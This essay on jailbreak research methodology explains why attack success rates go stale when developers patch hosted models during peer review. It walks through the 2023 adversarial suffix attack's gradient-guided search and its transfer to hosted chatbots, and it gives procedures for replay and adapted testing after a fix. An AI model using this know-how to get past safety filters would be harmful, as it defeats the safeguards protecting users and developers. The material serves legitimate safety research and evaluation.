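# Jailbreak and attack findings that developers patch before peer review is finished

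## Why an attack paper can be out of date before it is accepted

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A researcher who finds one often tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or announced delay. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure and the delay an embargo. Meanwhile, the developer may issue a patch, which is any change to the model, the filters around it or the interface customers use that stops a known attack. Some patches arrive within weeks, others take months, and some later fail. Peer review is slow, so the developer may have changed the system by the time a paper is accepted, and the success rate it reports may no longer apply.

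### What an attack success rate measures

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's replies, and further training makes the kinds they preferred more likely, including refusals when people chose them. This training does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier, so an unusual enough input can still bring it out. Developers therefore also put filters outside the model to detect and block inputs or outputs that fall into forbidden categories, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Do Anything Now*.

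Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that sets up a role-play or a false pretext. Others use an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that the attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built on one model works on another. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), a large comparison of attack methods, gives the standard formula:

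attack success rate = n / m

An attack's success rate is n/m, where m is the number of forbidden requests in the test and n is the number for which the attack obtained the forbidden help. This fraction means little unless readers also know who judged the replies, how many attempts the attacker had, and which version of the model answered.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", explain that early studies searched the reply for certain strings and that most later ones used another language model as the judge. Many implementations still count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. The judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer adds an output filter that works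 much like the judge, the measured success rate can drop almost to zero while harmful replies that both miss still get through. *Comprehensive Assessment* used GPT-4 as its judge and checked it against human labels, which gives the reader some idea of the judge's error.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many tries it gets per request. Suppose an attack succeeds on one try in ten and the tries are independent. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 10%. With ten tries, where any success counts, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for the same attack and model. *Comprehensive Assessment* took one response per prompt. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, which describes an automated search for suffixes, allowed the search to restart several times. The percentages from the two papers are not comparable without correcting for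 this difference.

### Who can change the model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a researcher who keeps the file, the code and the settings can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and others can check it. A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can change the system behind the interface without telling customers. The adaptive attacks study tested both kinds. Its experiments on the open-weight models Llama-2 and Gemma can still be checked, but checking its results on GPT-4o and Claude depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic keep online.

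Developers reduce the problem by offering snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a hosted model. A moving name instead points to whichever version is current. A 2023 OpenAI blog post, quoted in the thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the name gpt-4 "points to the latest model version", while a customer who asks for gpt-4-0314 keeps getting that version.

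A developer can change the model behind a name several times within a few months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company introduced the name chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and updated the snapshot behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A team that tested an attack on chat-latest in early June and again in mid-October would have tested two different models.

The format of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. The company changed its naming convention between the two releases. A methods section therefore identifies the exact version tested if it gives the name claude-sonnet-4-6, but not if it gives only claude-sonnet-4-5.

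A model's identifier guarantees only that its weights stay the same. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change under the same identifier, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. This probably matters little to most customers, but it is very important to jailbreak researchers. A safety classifier is one of the first things a developer would adjust to stop a known attack, so the attack can be patched without any change to the identifier.

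Developers also retire snapshots. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. The snapshot gpt-4-0314 shut down on 26 March 2026, about three years after its date. The first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later, and some attack papers take longer than that to get from preprint to publication.

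### From preprint to proceedings

Most machine-learning papers become public twice, first as an unreviewed preprint and later in conference proceedings. The authors submit the paper to a conference at about the same time as they post the preprint, or some months later. Reviewers write reports, the authors answer them in a rebuttal and may revise the paper, and the organisers accept or reject it. If it is accepted, the authors prepare a final version for the proceedings.

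For the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), papers were due on 1 October 2024 and reviews on 3 November. Authors and reviewers held discussions from 13 to 26 November, decisions went out on 22 January 2025, final versions were due on 14 March, and the conference opened on 24 April. The decision came sixteen weeks after submission, and the conference nearly seven months after. ICLR allowed a near-identical preprint to stay online throughout. Authors could upload revisions until 27 November, which gave them two weeks after seeing the reviews to add a new experiment to the discussion. If a developer blocked the attack in mid-December, the January decision was based on a draft that the authors could no longer update.

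Three papers give an idea of the total delay.

The adaptive attacks study, which reports 100% success on every model it lists, went online in April 2024 and appeared at ICLR in April 2025. About half of that year passed before the submission deadline. The ICLR abstract lists GPT-4o among the targets, and OpenAI dates the earliest snapshot of that model 13 May 2024, so the authors must have added at least one target after the preprint first appeared.

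*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* appeared as a preprint in February 2024. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented the study seventeen months later, under the new title *JailbreakRadar*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which opened on 27 July 2025. The preprint identifies its OpenAI targets only as gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. Both names can point to different snapshots over time, so a reader cannot tell from them which snapshots answered the prompts. OpenAI scheduled both names to shut down on 23 October 2026, after which they can no longer be used to query any snapshot.

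On 7 August 2023, Shen and colleagues posted a study of jailbreaks that circulate online, and they posted a revised version on 15 May 2024. The study appeared at CCS, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer security conference, which opened on 14 October 2024. ACM CCS's *Call for papers* sets the opening day as the official publication date, so the study was published fourteen months and one week after it was first posted. Shen and colleagues kept testing after the first version, and the revised one covers a ChatGPT release of 6 November 2023 on which most of the collected prompts had largely stopped working. That release was eleven months old when the conference opened.

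Three papers are a small sample, and other attack papers will have moved faster or slower, but these suggest that slow reviewing is only part of the cause. CCS took 66 days from submission deadline to decision in both of its 2024 cycles, a small share of fourteen months. The rest of the time went to writing, revising, and waiting for the next deadline or the conference. Even if a conference halved its reviewing time, it would still publish many attack results about systems that their owners had since changed.

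### Can anyone measure progress on a system that keeps changing?

Rando and colleagues, at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, think the trouble in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, goes well beyond individual papers. Ten years ago, they write, the typical target was an image classifier. The researcher knew its architecture and training data, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and success meant a wrong label. Two groups working a year apart could attack the same model under the same rules and compare error rates. Even so, Rando and colleagues note, the field never really solved that problem.

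Many of the most influential language models are closed, and their owners update them without notice, so outsiders cannot be sure which version they are testing. They are usually testing a whole system, including processing before and after the model that they cannot see. Developers patch these systems as new attacks come out and often do not report the change. One paper argues that researchers therefore cannot confirm that a behaviour persists from one snapshot to the next or benchmark a proposed defence reliably, which makes meaningful comparison between approaches "nearly impossible".

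In a made-up example, one team's attack scores 80% on a hosted model in March, and another team's attack scores 40% under the same model name in October. The second attack may be weaker, the model may have become more robust in general, or the developer may have trained a filter on attacks like the first, which the second happened to resemble. Someone with access to the March system could find out which by running both attacks on it, but nobody outside the company has that access.

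They describe two other difficulties that make this worse. Attackers of language models face no agreed limit comparable to the old bound on pixel changes, so there is no standard attack of known strength to run against each new version. Human experts also tend to find better attacks than automated search does. A low attack success rate on a new version may therefore mean only that no skilled person has spent much time attacking it yet.

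Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that the field must be making progress because newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They grant that this may be true of the average attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst case, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack. Another reply is that layers of filters, plus some secrecy about how they work, may reduce the risk enough. They accept that this protects users, but object that the filters and secrecy also stop outsiders from testing the system rigorously. A more optimistic reply is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier.

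Their argument seems right about unannounced filter changes and model names that are reassigned to new versions, but somewhat too strong as a general claim. Where a developer keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, two teams can compare attacks on it for as long as it stays online, although changes to the classifiers around it could still affect the results. Developers also announce some changes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected an image-processing fault in two GPT-6 models three days after their release. It kept the models' names but announced the change and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. Open-weight models let researchers repeat an attack exactly, but they can't show how it fares against the filters a company runs around its own hosted model, which is often the main question in jailbreak research.

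Rando and colleagues also propose that authors state whether a paper is meant to expose a vulnerability in a real system or to add to the scientific understanding of attacks. A paper meant to expose a vulnerability can succeed by getting its own attack blocked, but one meant to add to understanding has to show something that still holds after the patch.

Patches that arrive before peer review ends raise three practical questions. The first is what a researcher should do while the attack still works, since the chance to record it may end without warning. The second is what the fix proves. A replay test, which runs the original inputs unchanged on the later version, may fail while an adapted test, which runs the method again to find new inputs, succeeds. In that case the patch has blocked particular inputs but not removed the vulnerability class, the underlying weakness that many different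 inputs exploit. The third is how a reviewer should judge a result that nobody can reproduce any more, when the reason may be that the developer believed it and acted on it.

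## The 2023 adversarial suffix attack and what became of its results

On 27 July 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI published a method for finding jailbreaks automatically in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team searched for adversarial suffixes on small open-weight models, then pasted the results into hosted chatbots. Many of the suffixes worked there too, although the search had no access to those systems. Within five days, a journalist reported that the chatbot companies had blocked the published examples. Later studies found much lower success rates for the same method on some hosted models, but patching explains only part of the difference.

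### How the search works

Earlier researchers had noticed that a language model that starts to comply with a request usually continues, and the attack exploits this tendency. The search therefore only has to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, without needing an example of a forbidden answer.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Take a request x, a suffix s and a compliant opening y made up of the tokens y₁ to y_H. The search tries to minimise the following quantity, called the loss:

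L(s) = − log p(y | x, s) = − [log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, s, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)]

The loss is small when the model is likely to produce the whole opening. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer instead, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would help little with other requests. Targeting only the first word is not specific enough, because the search may find a suffix that makes the model agree to do something else. Making the opening restate the request avoids this.

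Finding a good suffix is hard because tokens are discrete, so the program can't move gradually from one to another, and testing every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. With an open-weight model, however, the program can compute a gradient, which estimates how a small change in the input would affect the loss. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each position in the suffix. It then samples from the shortlists, runs the model on each candidate to measure the true loss, keeps the best single replacement and repeats the process.

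The team runs the model on the candidates because the gradient is only a rough guide. It describes the effect of mixing in a little of another token, but the program has to swap the whole token. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, co-author Kolter (2023) called the procedure about the simplest one that uses gradients at all. Most of the procedure came from AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in advance and looks for replacements only there. Zou and colleagues considered all positions at every step. On Meta's Llama-2-Chat, a suffix from AutoPrompt worked on 35% of new requests and one from their method worked on 84%.

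To get a suffix that works widely, the team added up the losses for many requests and several models:

minimise over s: Σⱼ Σₖ Lⱼₖ(s)

Here Lⱼₖ is the loss for request j on model k. The search used 25 requests and added each new one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The team found two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot trained on conversations with ChatGPT. For a third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. As the search went on, success on hosted models rose at first and then fell, probably because the suffix became too specialised to the models used to find it.

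### The rates on hosted models

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had broken Meta's open model and was discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The team had not planned to attack commercial systems and was surprised that the attack worked.

They then tested five hosted models on 388 requests that the search had not used. The table gives the attack success rates reported in the paper.

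| Hosted model | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Three suffixes joined into one | Up to four suffixes, any success counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
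| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The headline rates are in the last column, where a request counted as broken if any of four suffixes worked (three short ones and the long joined one). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude models gave one reply to each suffix. For PaLM-2, the Google model behind Bard, the team checked eight replies per suffix because its replies varied. That allows up to 32 replies per request, so the 66% for PaLM-2 is not comparable with the 47% for GPT-4.

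The paper also gives conflicting figures for the two OpenAI models. Its results table has 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, while the running text has 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction mentions success rates of "up to 84%". In the paper's first week, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier, 2023) quoted the higher figures from a news report. The slides for *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a talk by Wang, Wang, Zou and colleagues, have 87% and 47%, in line with the table. Perhaps the team updated the table and forgot the text, but they don't explain the difference. For GPT-4, the difference is about 26 of the 388 requests, and only the higher figure means that the attack worked on more than half of them.

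Zou and colleagues identified their OpenAI targets by snapshot, as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, but gave only the names of Claude 2 and PaLM-2.

The rate for Claude 2 was about eight out of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues were reluctant to credit the model's training for this. They noticed what looked like a filter on Claude's chat interface that rejected some inputs before the model saw them, which the developer interface did not seem to have. They also got Claude 2 to comply in at least one further case by holding a short preparatory exchange before using the suffix.

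One author also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The rates in the table therefore probably underestimate what a patient attacker could have done in July 2023.

### What the team disclosed, and why they published

Metz (2023), reporting for the New York Times on the day of the paper's release, wrote that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods "earlier in the week". The paper also lists Meta among the companies notified. The three chatbot companies therefore had a few days' notice at most, enough time to block a string but not to retrain a model.

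The team released the paper, the code, the test requests and some of the suffixes. They described this as disclosing the research in full, but it covered the method and not every working example. Metz reported that they withheld some suffixes to limit misuse, and the paper omits complete prompts.

The researchers published mainly because they thought secrecy would achieve little. The technique was simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any determined group could have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already easy to get, so they thought their attack added little harm for now. They expected the danger to grow once people let language models act on their own, such as by reading web pages and carrying out tasks, and they wanted the weakness to be widely known before then.

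This reasoning seems sound for the chatbots of 2023, but it depends on a judgement about harm that must be made again for each new generation of models.

On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues wrote that some of the exact strings would probably stop working after a while, since the companies knew about them. They said it was unclear how to fix the underlying problem, or whether a fix was possible. They pointed to computer vision, where researchers had spent ten years on similar attacks without finding a solution.

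### When the published strings stopped working

No source gives a measured date. What survives is a handful of news reports, individual attempts and recollections, most of them anecdotal.

On 27 July, the day of release, Willison (2023), a software developer, tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and found that it "worked exactly as described". He tested only that string, and he used his own tool instead of the chat website, so the result doesn't show what its visitors would have seen.

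The evidence that Google blocked the strings on Bard is weaker still. A commenter on Schneier's post relayed a report in The Register that a Google researcher could not reproduce the paper's examples on Bard. Kolter replied that the process involves some randomness. Google may have blocked the strings by then, but the failed attempt doesn't show that. The team had checked eight PaLM-2 replies per suffix because the model didn't answer the same way each time.

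On 1 August, Knight (2023) reported in the Wired article *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT—and No One Knows How to Stop It* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper. This is the earliest dated report of a patch. Kolter sent the magazine new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these." In the previous section's terms, a replay test would have failed by 1 August, but an adapted test would have succeeded.

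The companies' public statements were vaguer than Knight's report, and none gave a date for a fix or explained how it worked. OpenAI said it was always working to make its models more robust and mentioned "a general and agile way" to fix weaknesses that new attacks reveal. Google said it had built guardrails into Bard like those the research proposed and would keep improving them. Anthropic said it was experimenting with stronger guardrails in the model and more layers of defence around it, and told Metz there was more work to do.

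Fast Company, summarising the Wired article, wrote that the early warning had given the companies time to block the exact attacks. That may be true of some products, but Willison's success on release day suggests that OpenAI had not yet blocked the attacks everywhere its model was available.

In the December talk, Kolter said he did not think the companies had done anything in response to the warning except add a pattern match for the exact string that appeared in press coverage, perhaps because so many people were trying it. This is broadly consistent with Knight's report, but Kolter was inferring the companies' defences from outside.

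Kolter also said that the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT about two months before the talk, around October 2023. The chatbot would start to answer, then stop and refuse. He guessed that OpenAI had added a second model to moderate replies and later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but said he could not confirm this. If he was right, OpenAI deployed a broader defence than a pattern match and then withdrew it, so an attack that failed in October could work again in December.

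In December, Kolter opened the talk with a live demonstration of the attack on GPT-3.5. He warned that it worked about half the time and was harder on GPT-4, but it succeeded on the first attempt. The suffix was different from the one newspapers had printed in July, so the demonstration shows that the method still produced working suffixes, but not whether the July suffix worked again.

Claude 1 had also become much harder to break, and Kolter believed that Anthropic had applied to it whatever made Claude 2 resistant. His team could still break Claude 1 with some manual work. The paper's 47.9% figure was therefore out of date within five months, although Kolter gave no new one.

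### Later attempts to transfer suffixes

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench*, a public test of 100 forbidden requests, and ran several known attacks on it. For the suffix attack, they used Vicuna to find a separate suffix for each request, then tried those suffixes on later OpenAI snapshots. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests with Vicuna, 47% with gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 4% with gpt-4-0125-preview.

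Chao and colleagues thought their success rates were lower than earlier ones mainly because their requests were harder and their judge was stricter. They attribute a string-matching judge to the 2023 paper, although Zou and colleagues also mention using human judgement. When Chao and colleagues tested that judge on 300 examples labelled by three experts, it agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless examples as successful attacks. The judge they chose instead, a version of Llama 3, agreed with the experts 91% of the time. The 2023 rates are probably too high, but these error rates can't be used to correct them because they were measured on different replies.

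The number of attempts changed as well. The 86.6% reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023 allowed up to four suffixes, so the later figure of 47% doesn't show that OpenAI had halved the problem. With a single suffix found on Vicuna, Zou and colleagues got 34.3%, which is lower than the later result even though the later judge was stricter. Making a suffix for each request may have raised the later figure. On GPT-4, the success rate still fell in this fairer comparison, from 34.5% to 4%.

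Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, asked whether the suffixes had ever transferred as widely as people believed. They submitted it to the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in mid-2024, and it came out in August 2025. They worked mainly with 13 open-weight models, which could not be secretly patched. They repeated the search on the three combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, made three suffixes for each, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies.

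Some suffixes carried over to models trained to refuse using only example replies, but suffixes barely raised the rate on the six models also trained on preferences between replies (the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models). The test favoured the suffixes, since Meade and colleagues evaluated them on the same 25 requests they had used in the search. Suffixes also failed to carry over between two sizes of Llama-2. Even suffixes found by searching directly on the larger Llama-2 raised the rate by only four percentage points on average.

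Meade and colleagues followed the 2023 experiment's original procedure for five models, using its string-matching judge and 388 new requests. They got similar results for the four models on which Zou and colleagues had reported transfer, but found no transfer to the fifth, Llama-2-Chat. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama-2-Chat among their targets but, as Meade and colleagues point out, gave no transfer rate for it. Meade and colleagues don't think the 2023 experiment was wrong, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to include when saying that an attack "transfers".

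Meade and colleagues usually searched for longer than Zou and colleagues had, and the 2023 paper found that a longer search can damage transfer. The longer searches could explain some of the failures on Gemma and Starling, but not those on Llama-2-Chat, where the suffixes also failed after a search of the original length.

They also tried the hosted models and found that suffixes still transferred to GPT-3.5 but hardly at all to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from this because OpenAI might have patched either model without their knowledge.

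Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, collected suffixes that had broken four open-weight models at once and used them to train a language model that can write hundreds of new ones for a single request. They tried 200 suffixes on each of 50 requests and counted a success only when two judges agreed. They also tested the original multi-model suffix method on two of the snapshots, where it did badly.

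| Study | Snapshot | What the attacker tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Up to four suffixes | 86.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | gpt-4-0314 | Up to four suffixes | 46.9% |
| Chao and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | One suffix made for each request | 47% |
| Chao and colleagues | gpt-4-0125-preview | One suffix made for each request | 4% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0125 | Original multi-model method | 12% |
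| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0125 | 200 generated suffixes | 96% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, 0613 | Original multi-model method | 0% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, 0613 | 200 generated suffixes | 12% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 200 generated suffixes | 18% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024 | 200 generated suffixes | 24% |

Adding a short phrase of agreement after the generated suffix raised the rate on GPT-4 to 22%, but made no difference on GPT-4o.

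The 18% success rate on GPT-4o represents nine requests out of 50, with up to 200 tries at each. If every request were equally hard and the tries were independent, each try would have about a one in a thousand chance of success. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since some requests are easier than others, but the calculation shows how weak each suffix had become. That weakness might not deter an attacker, because generating another 200 suffixes takes little time.

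### Patch, newer model or unreliable transfer?

A patch is a good explanation for why the July strings failed. Knight reported one within days, and Kolter's account of a pattern match makes sense. But that kind of patch stops only the strings it matches. Chao et al., Meade et al., and Kumar et al. all generated new suffixes, so blocking the old ones would not have lowered their success rates.

A broader filter could have blocked the attack. Chao and colleagues tested one that rejects text another language model finds very improbable, as most of these suffixes are. It cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 3% on Vicuna and from 47% to zero on GPT-3.5. If OpenAI had quietly added such a filter to its models, outsiders would have seen the success rate fall sharply. OpenAI probably didn't do this for GPT-3.5, because Kumar and colleagues still jailbroke it on 96% of requests with 200 nonsensical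 suffixes. It might have filtered only GPT-4, but there is no evidence that it did.

Kumar and colleagues found that the original method failed on all 50 requests with GPT-4's 0613 snapshot. That snapshot's weights can't contain a fix for the attack, because OpenAI made it in June 2023, about six weeks before the original paper came out and before its researchers told the company about the attack. Unless a filter outside the model was responsible, the failures must come from differences between the March and June versions, from suffixes that never transferred well, or from the change of judge.

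The effect of newer models is harder to judge. The generated suffixes had a 24% success rate on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, compared with 96% on GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o was no more resistant than the GPT-4 snapshot from eleven months earlier. Zou and colleagues had already found lower success rates on newer models, but warned against reading too much into them. Because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, suffixes found on Vicuna might suit GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4 or Claude. They suggested training similar models on replies from Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack would then work better on those two.

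Kolter was less convinced by the Vicuna explanation, since the suffixes also worked on models with no such connection. He thought transfer most likely came from the web text that all these models share. The results of Meade and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this, because the suffixes had almost no effect on Llama-2 and Gemma, which presumably learned from much of the same text. Perhaps shared text makes transfer possible and later training on preferences usually suppresses it, but GPT-3.5 also had that kind of training and remained easy to break.

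Unreliable transfer is probably the largest part of the explanation for GPT-4. In the July 2023 results, joining three suffixes almost doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and adding Guanaco to the search raised it on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. An attack this sensitive to the choice of source models could easily have failed on the next snapshot even if the developer had done nothing to block it. The headline rates counted the best of several attempts, which hid much of this unreliability.

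To measure precisely how much each of these causes contributed to the fall on GPT-4, researchers would have to run the July suffixes on gpt-4-0314 and a later snapshot, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. The next section describes this kind of controlled comparison. Because gpt-4-0314 is now offline, anyone who wants to apply a better judge to the original result must rely on replies saved in 2023.

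## Recording an attack before reporting it, and testing it again after the fix

A researcher who finds a new attack can run the controlled comparison that the studies of the 2023 suffixes lacked, but has to do about half the work before telling the developer. After the fix, the original system may no longer be available for testing, and nobody can then recover a detail missing from the notes.

### What to save before telling the developer

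The record has to let someone send the same inputs to a later version under the same conditions and score the replies in the same way. It should include:

- the full snapshot name and the date of every run, because a developer can change the filters around a snapshot without renaming it
- the interface, because a company's chat website and its developer interface may put different filters in front of the same model
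- the settings, such as the maximum reply length, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message)
- every input exactly as the researcher sent it, and every reply in full, including the failures
- the judge's version, its instructions and its verdict on each reply
- the attack code, with its random seeds and any limit on how long it searches

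Failed tries are worth recording because an attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and the suffix attack on only 31%. Huang and colleagues had 392 replies per request to choose from for their own attack, but only one for the suffix attack. A reader could work out the success rate for a single try from a log of every try, but not from the two percentages alone. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data they had were not enough.

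The researcher should also send the forbidden requests without the attack, using the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*. That study had found that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of them when asked once. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, the model complied with 83%.

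Part of that 83% has little to do with safety because some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Harmless requests inflate the success rate before a fix and would keep it high even after a perfect fix, because the model should still answer them.

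Saving the full replies lets someone score them again later with a better judge. If the original judge is a hosted model, it may change or disappear. Chao and colleagues found GPT-4 and Llama 3 about equally accurate as judges for JailbreakBench. They chose Llama 3 because it is open-weight, whereas GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it.

The last step before reporting an attack is to run it on an open-weight model and keep a copy of that model. Other people can then check that the attack works after the hosted model is gone. The copy also serves as a control. If the attack later fails on the hosted model but still works on the copy, the attack code and the judge are probably working. It is best to run the copy locally, because Chao and colleagues saw success rates differ by one to three percentage points when they used an outside company's hosted copy of Vicuna.

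An open-weight result can't stand in for the hosted one, however, since the attack may depend on a quirk of the hosted model.

### Three tests after the fix

The replay test comes first because it is the quickest. The researcher sends the saved inputs to the new version with the same settings, number of tries and judge. Repeating this at intervals from the day of the report would also show when the developer fixed the problem, which nobody established for the 2023 suffixes.

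A low replay rate is only weak evidence that inputs the attacker has not yet tried would also fail. Similarly, Chao and colleagues note that testing a defence with attacks found on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker who knows about the defence could achieve.

The adapted test, which reruns the whole method from scratch, has to match the original in search length, restarts and tries per request. A researcher who tries much harder the second time may conclude that the attack "still works" even though it now takes ten times as much effort. The result of a harder search is useful, but it belongs in a separate result with its own limits. Setting the limits in advance also helps, since researchers may be tempted to keep searching until something works.

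Testing a fix with one new input may not be enough, especially for suffix attacks that reuse a single string across many requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that some suffixes work on many more unseen requests than others from the same search method. If a researcher generates one new suffix after the fix and it fails, that suffix may have been a weak one.

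The third test uses harmless requests to detect overblocking, which is when a fix makes the model refuse things it should answer. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 forbidden requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, one forbidden request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. A crude keyword filter would probably block both.

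The researcher needs to run this control both before and after the fix. Chao and colleagues found that, with no added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Anyone who tested Llama-2 only after adding a defence might have blamed the defence for refusals the model already made without it. Some of the harmless requests are also borderline enough that companies could reasonably disagree about whether to answer them, so the change in the refusal rate is more informative than the rate itself.

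Using the same judge for every test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If α is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which an attack succeeds half the time and a judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. On the second system, it correctly identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes.

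A patch that changes how the model refuses can also cause a judge to misclassify replies. For example, the old version might refuse in one sentence, while the new one discusses the topic at length without giving any dangerous detail. A judge may mistake the longer reply for compliance, which would make the fix look less effective than it is. The researcher can check for this by having people label a sample of replies from both versions.

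### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A researcher tests an attack on 50 forbidden requests and reports it to the developer. After the fix, the researcher runs the replay test and an adapted test on the same requests with the same budget.

| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, before the fix | 46 of 50 | 92% | 81 to 97% |
| Replay test, after the fix | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1 to 13% |
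| Adapted test, after the fix | 37 of 50 | 74% | 60 to 84% |

The intervals give a range for the success rate the researcher would see over a very large number of similar requests. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly here. For the replay test it gives a range of −1% to 9%, but a success rate can't be negative. If all 50 replays had failed, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that 50 failures prove the attack can never work. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 7% in that case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated data and recommend Wilson's for small samples. Even with 100 questions, the familiar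 formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The adapted test shows that the method still works on about three-quarters of the requests, so the developer has blocked particular inputs and left most of the weakness in place. The first two rows alone would suggest that the attack had been almost eliminated, but a filter that had merely memorised the 50 saved inputs could have produced the same result. The wide gap between the two intervals doesn't rule this out.

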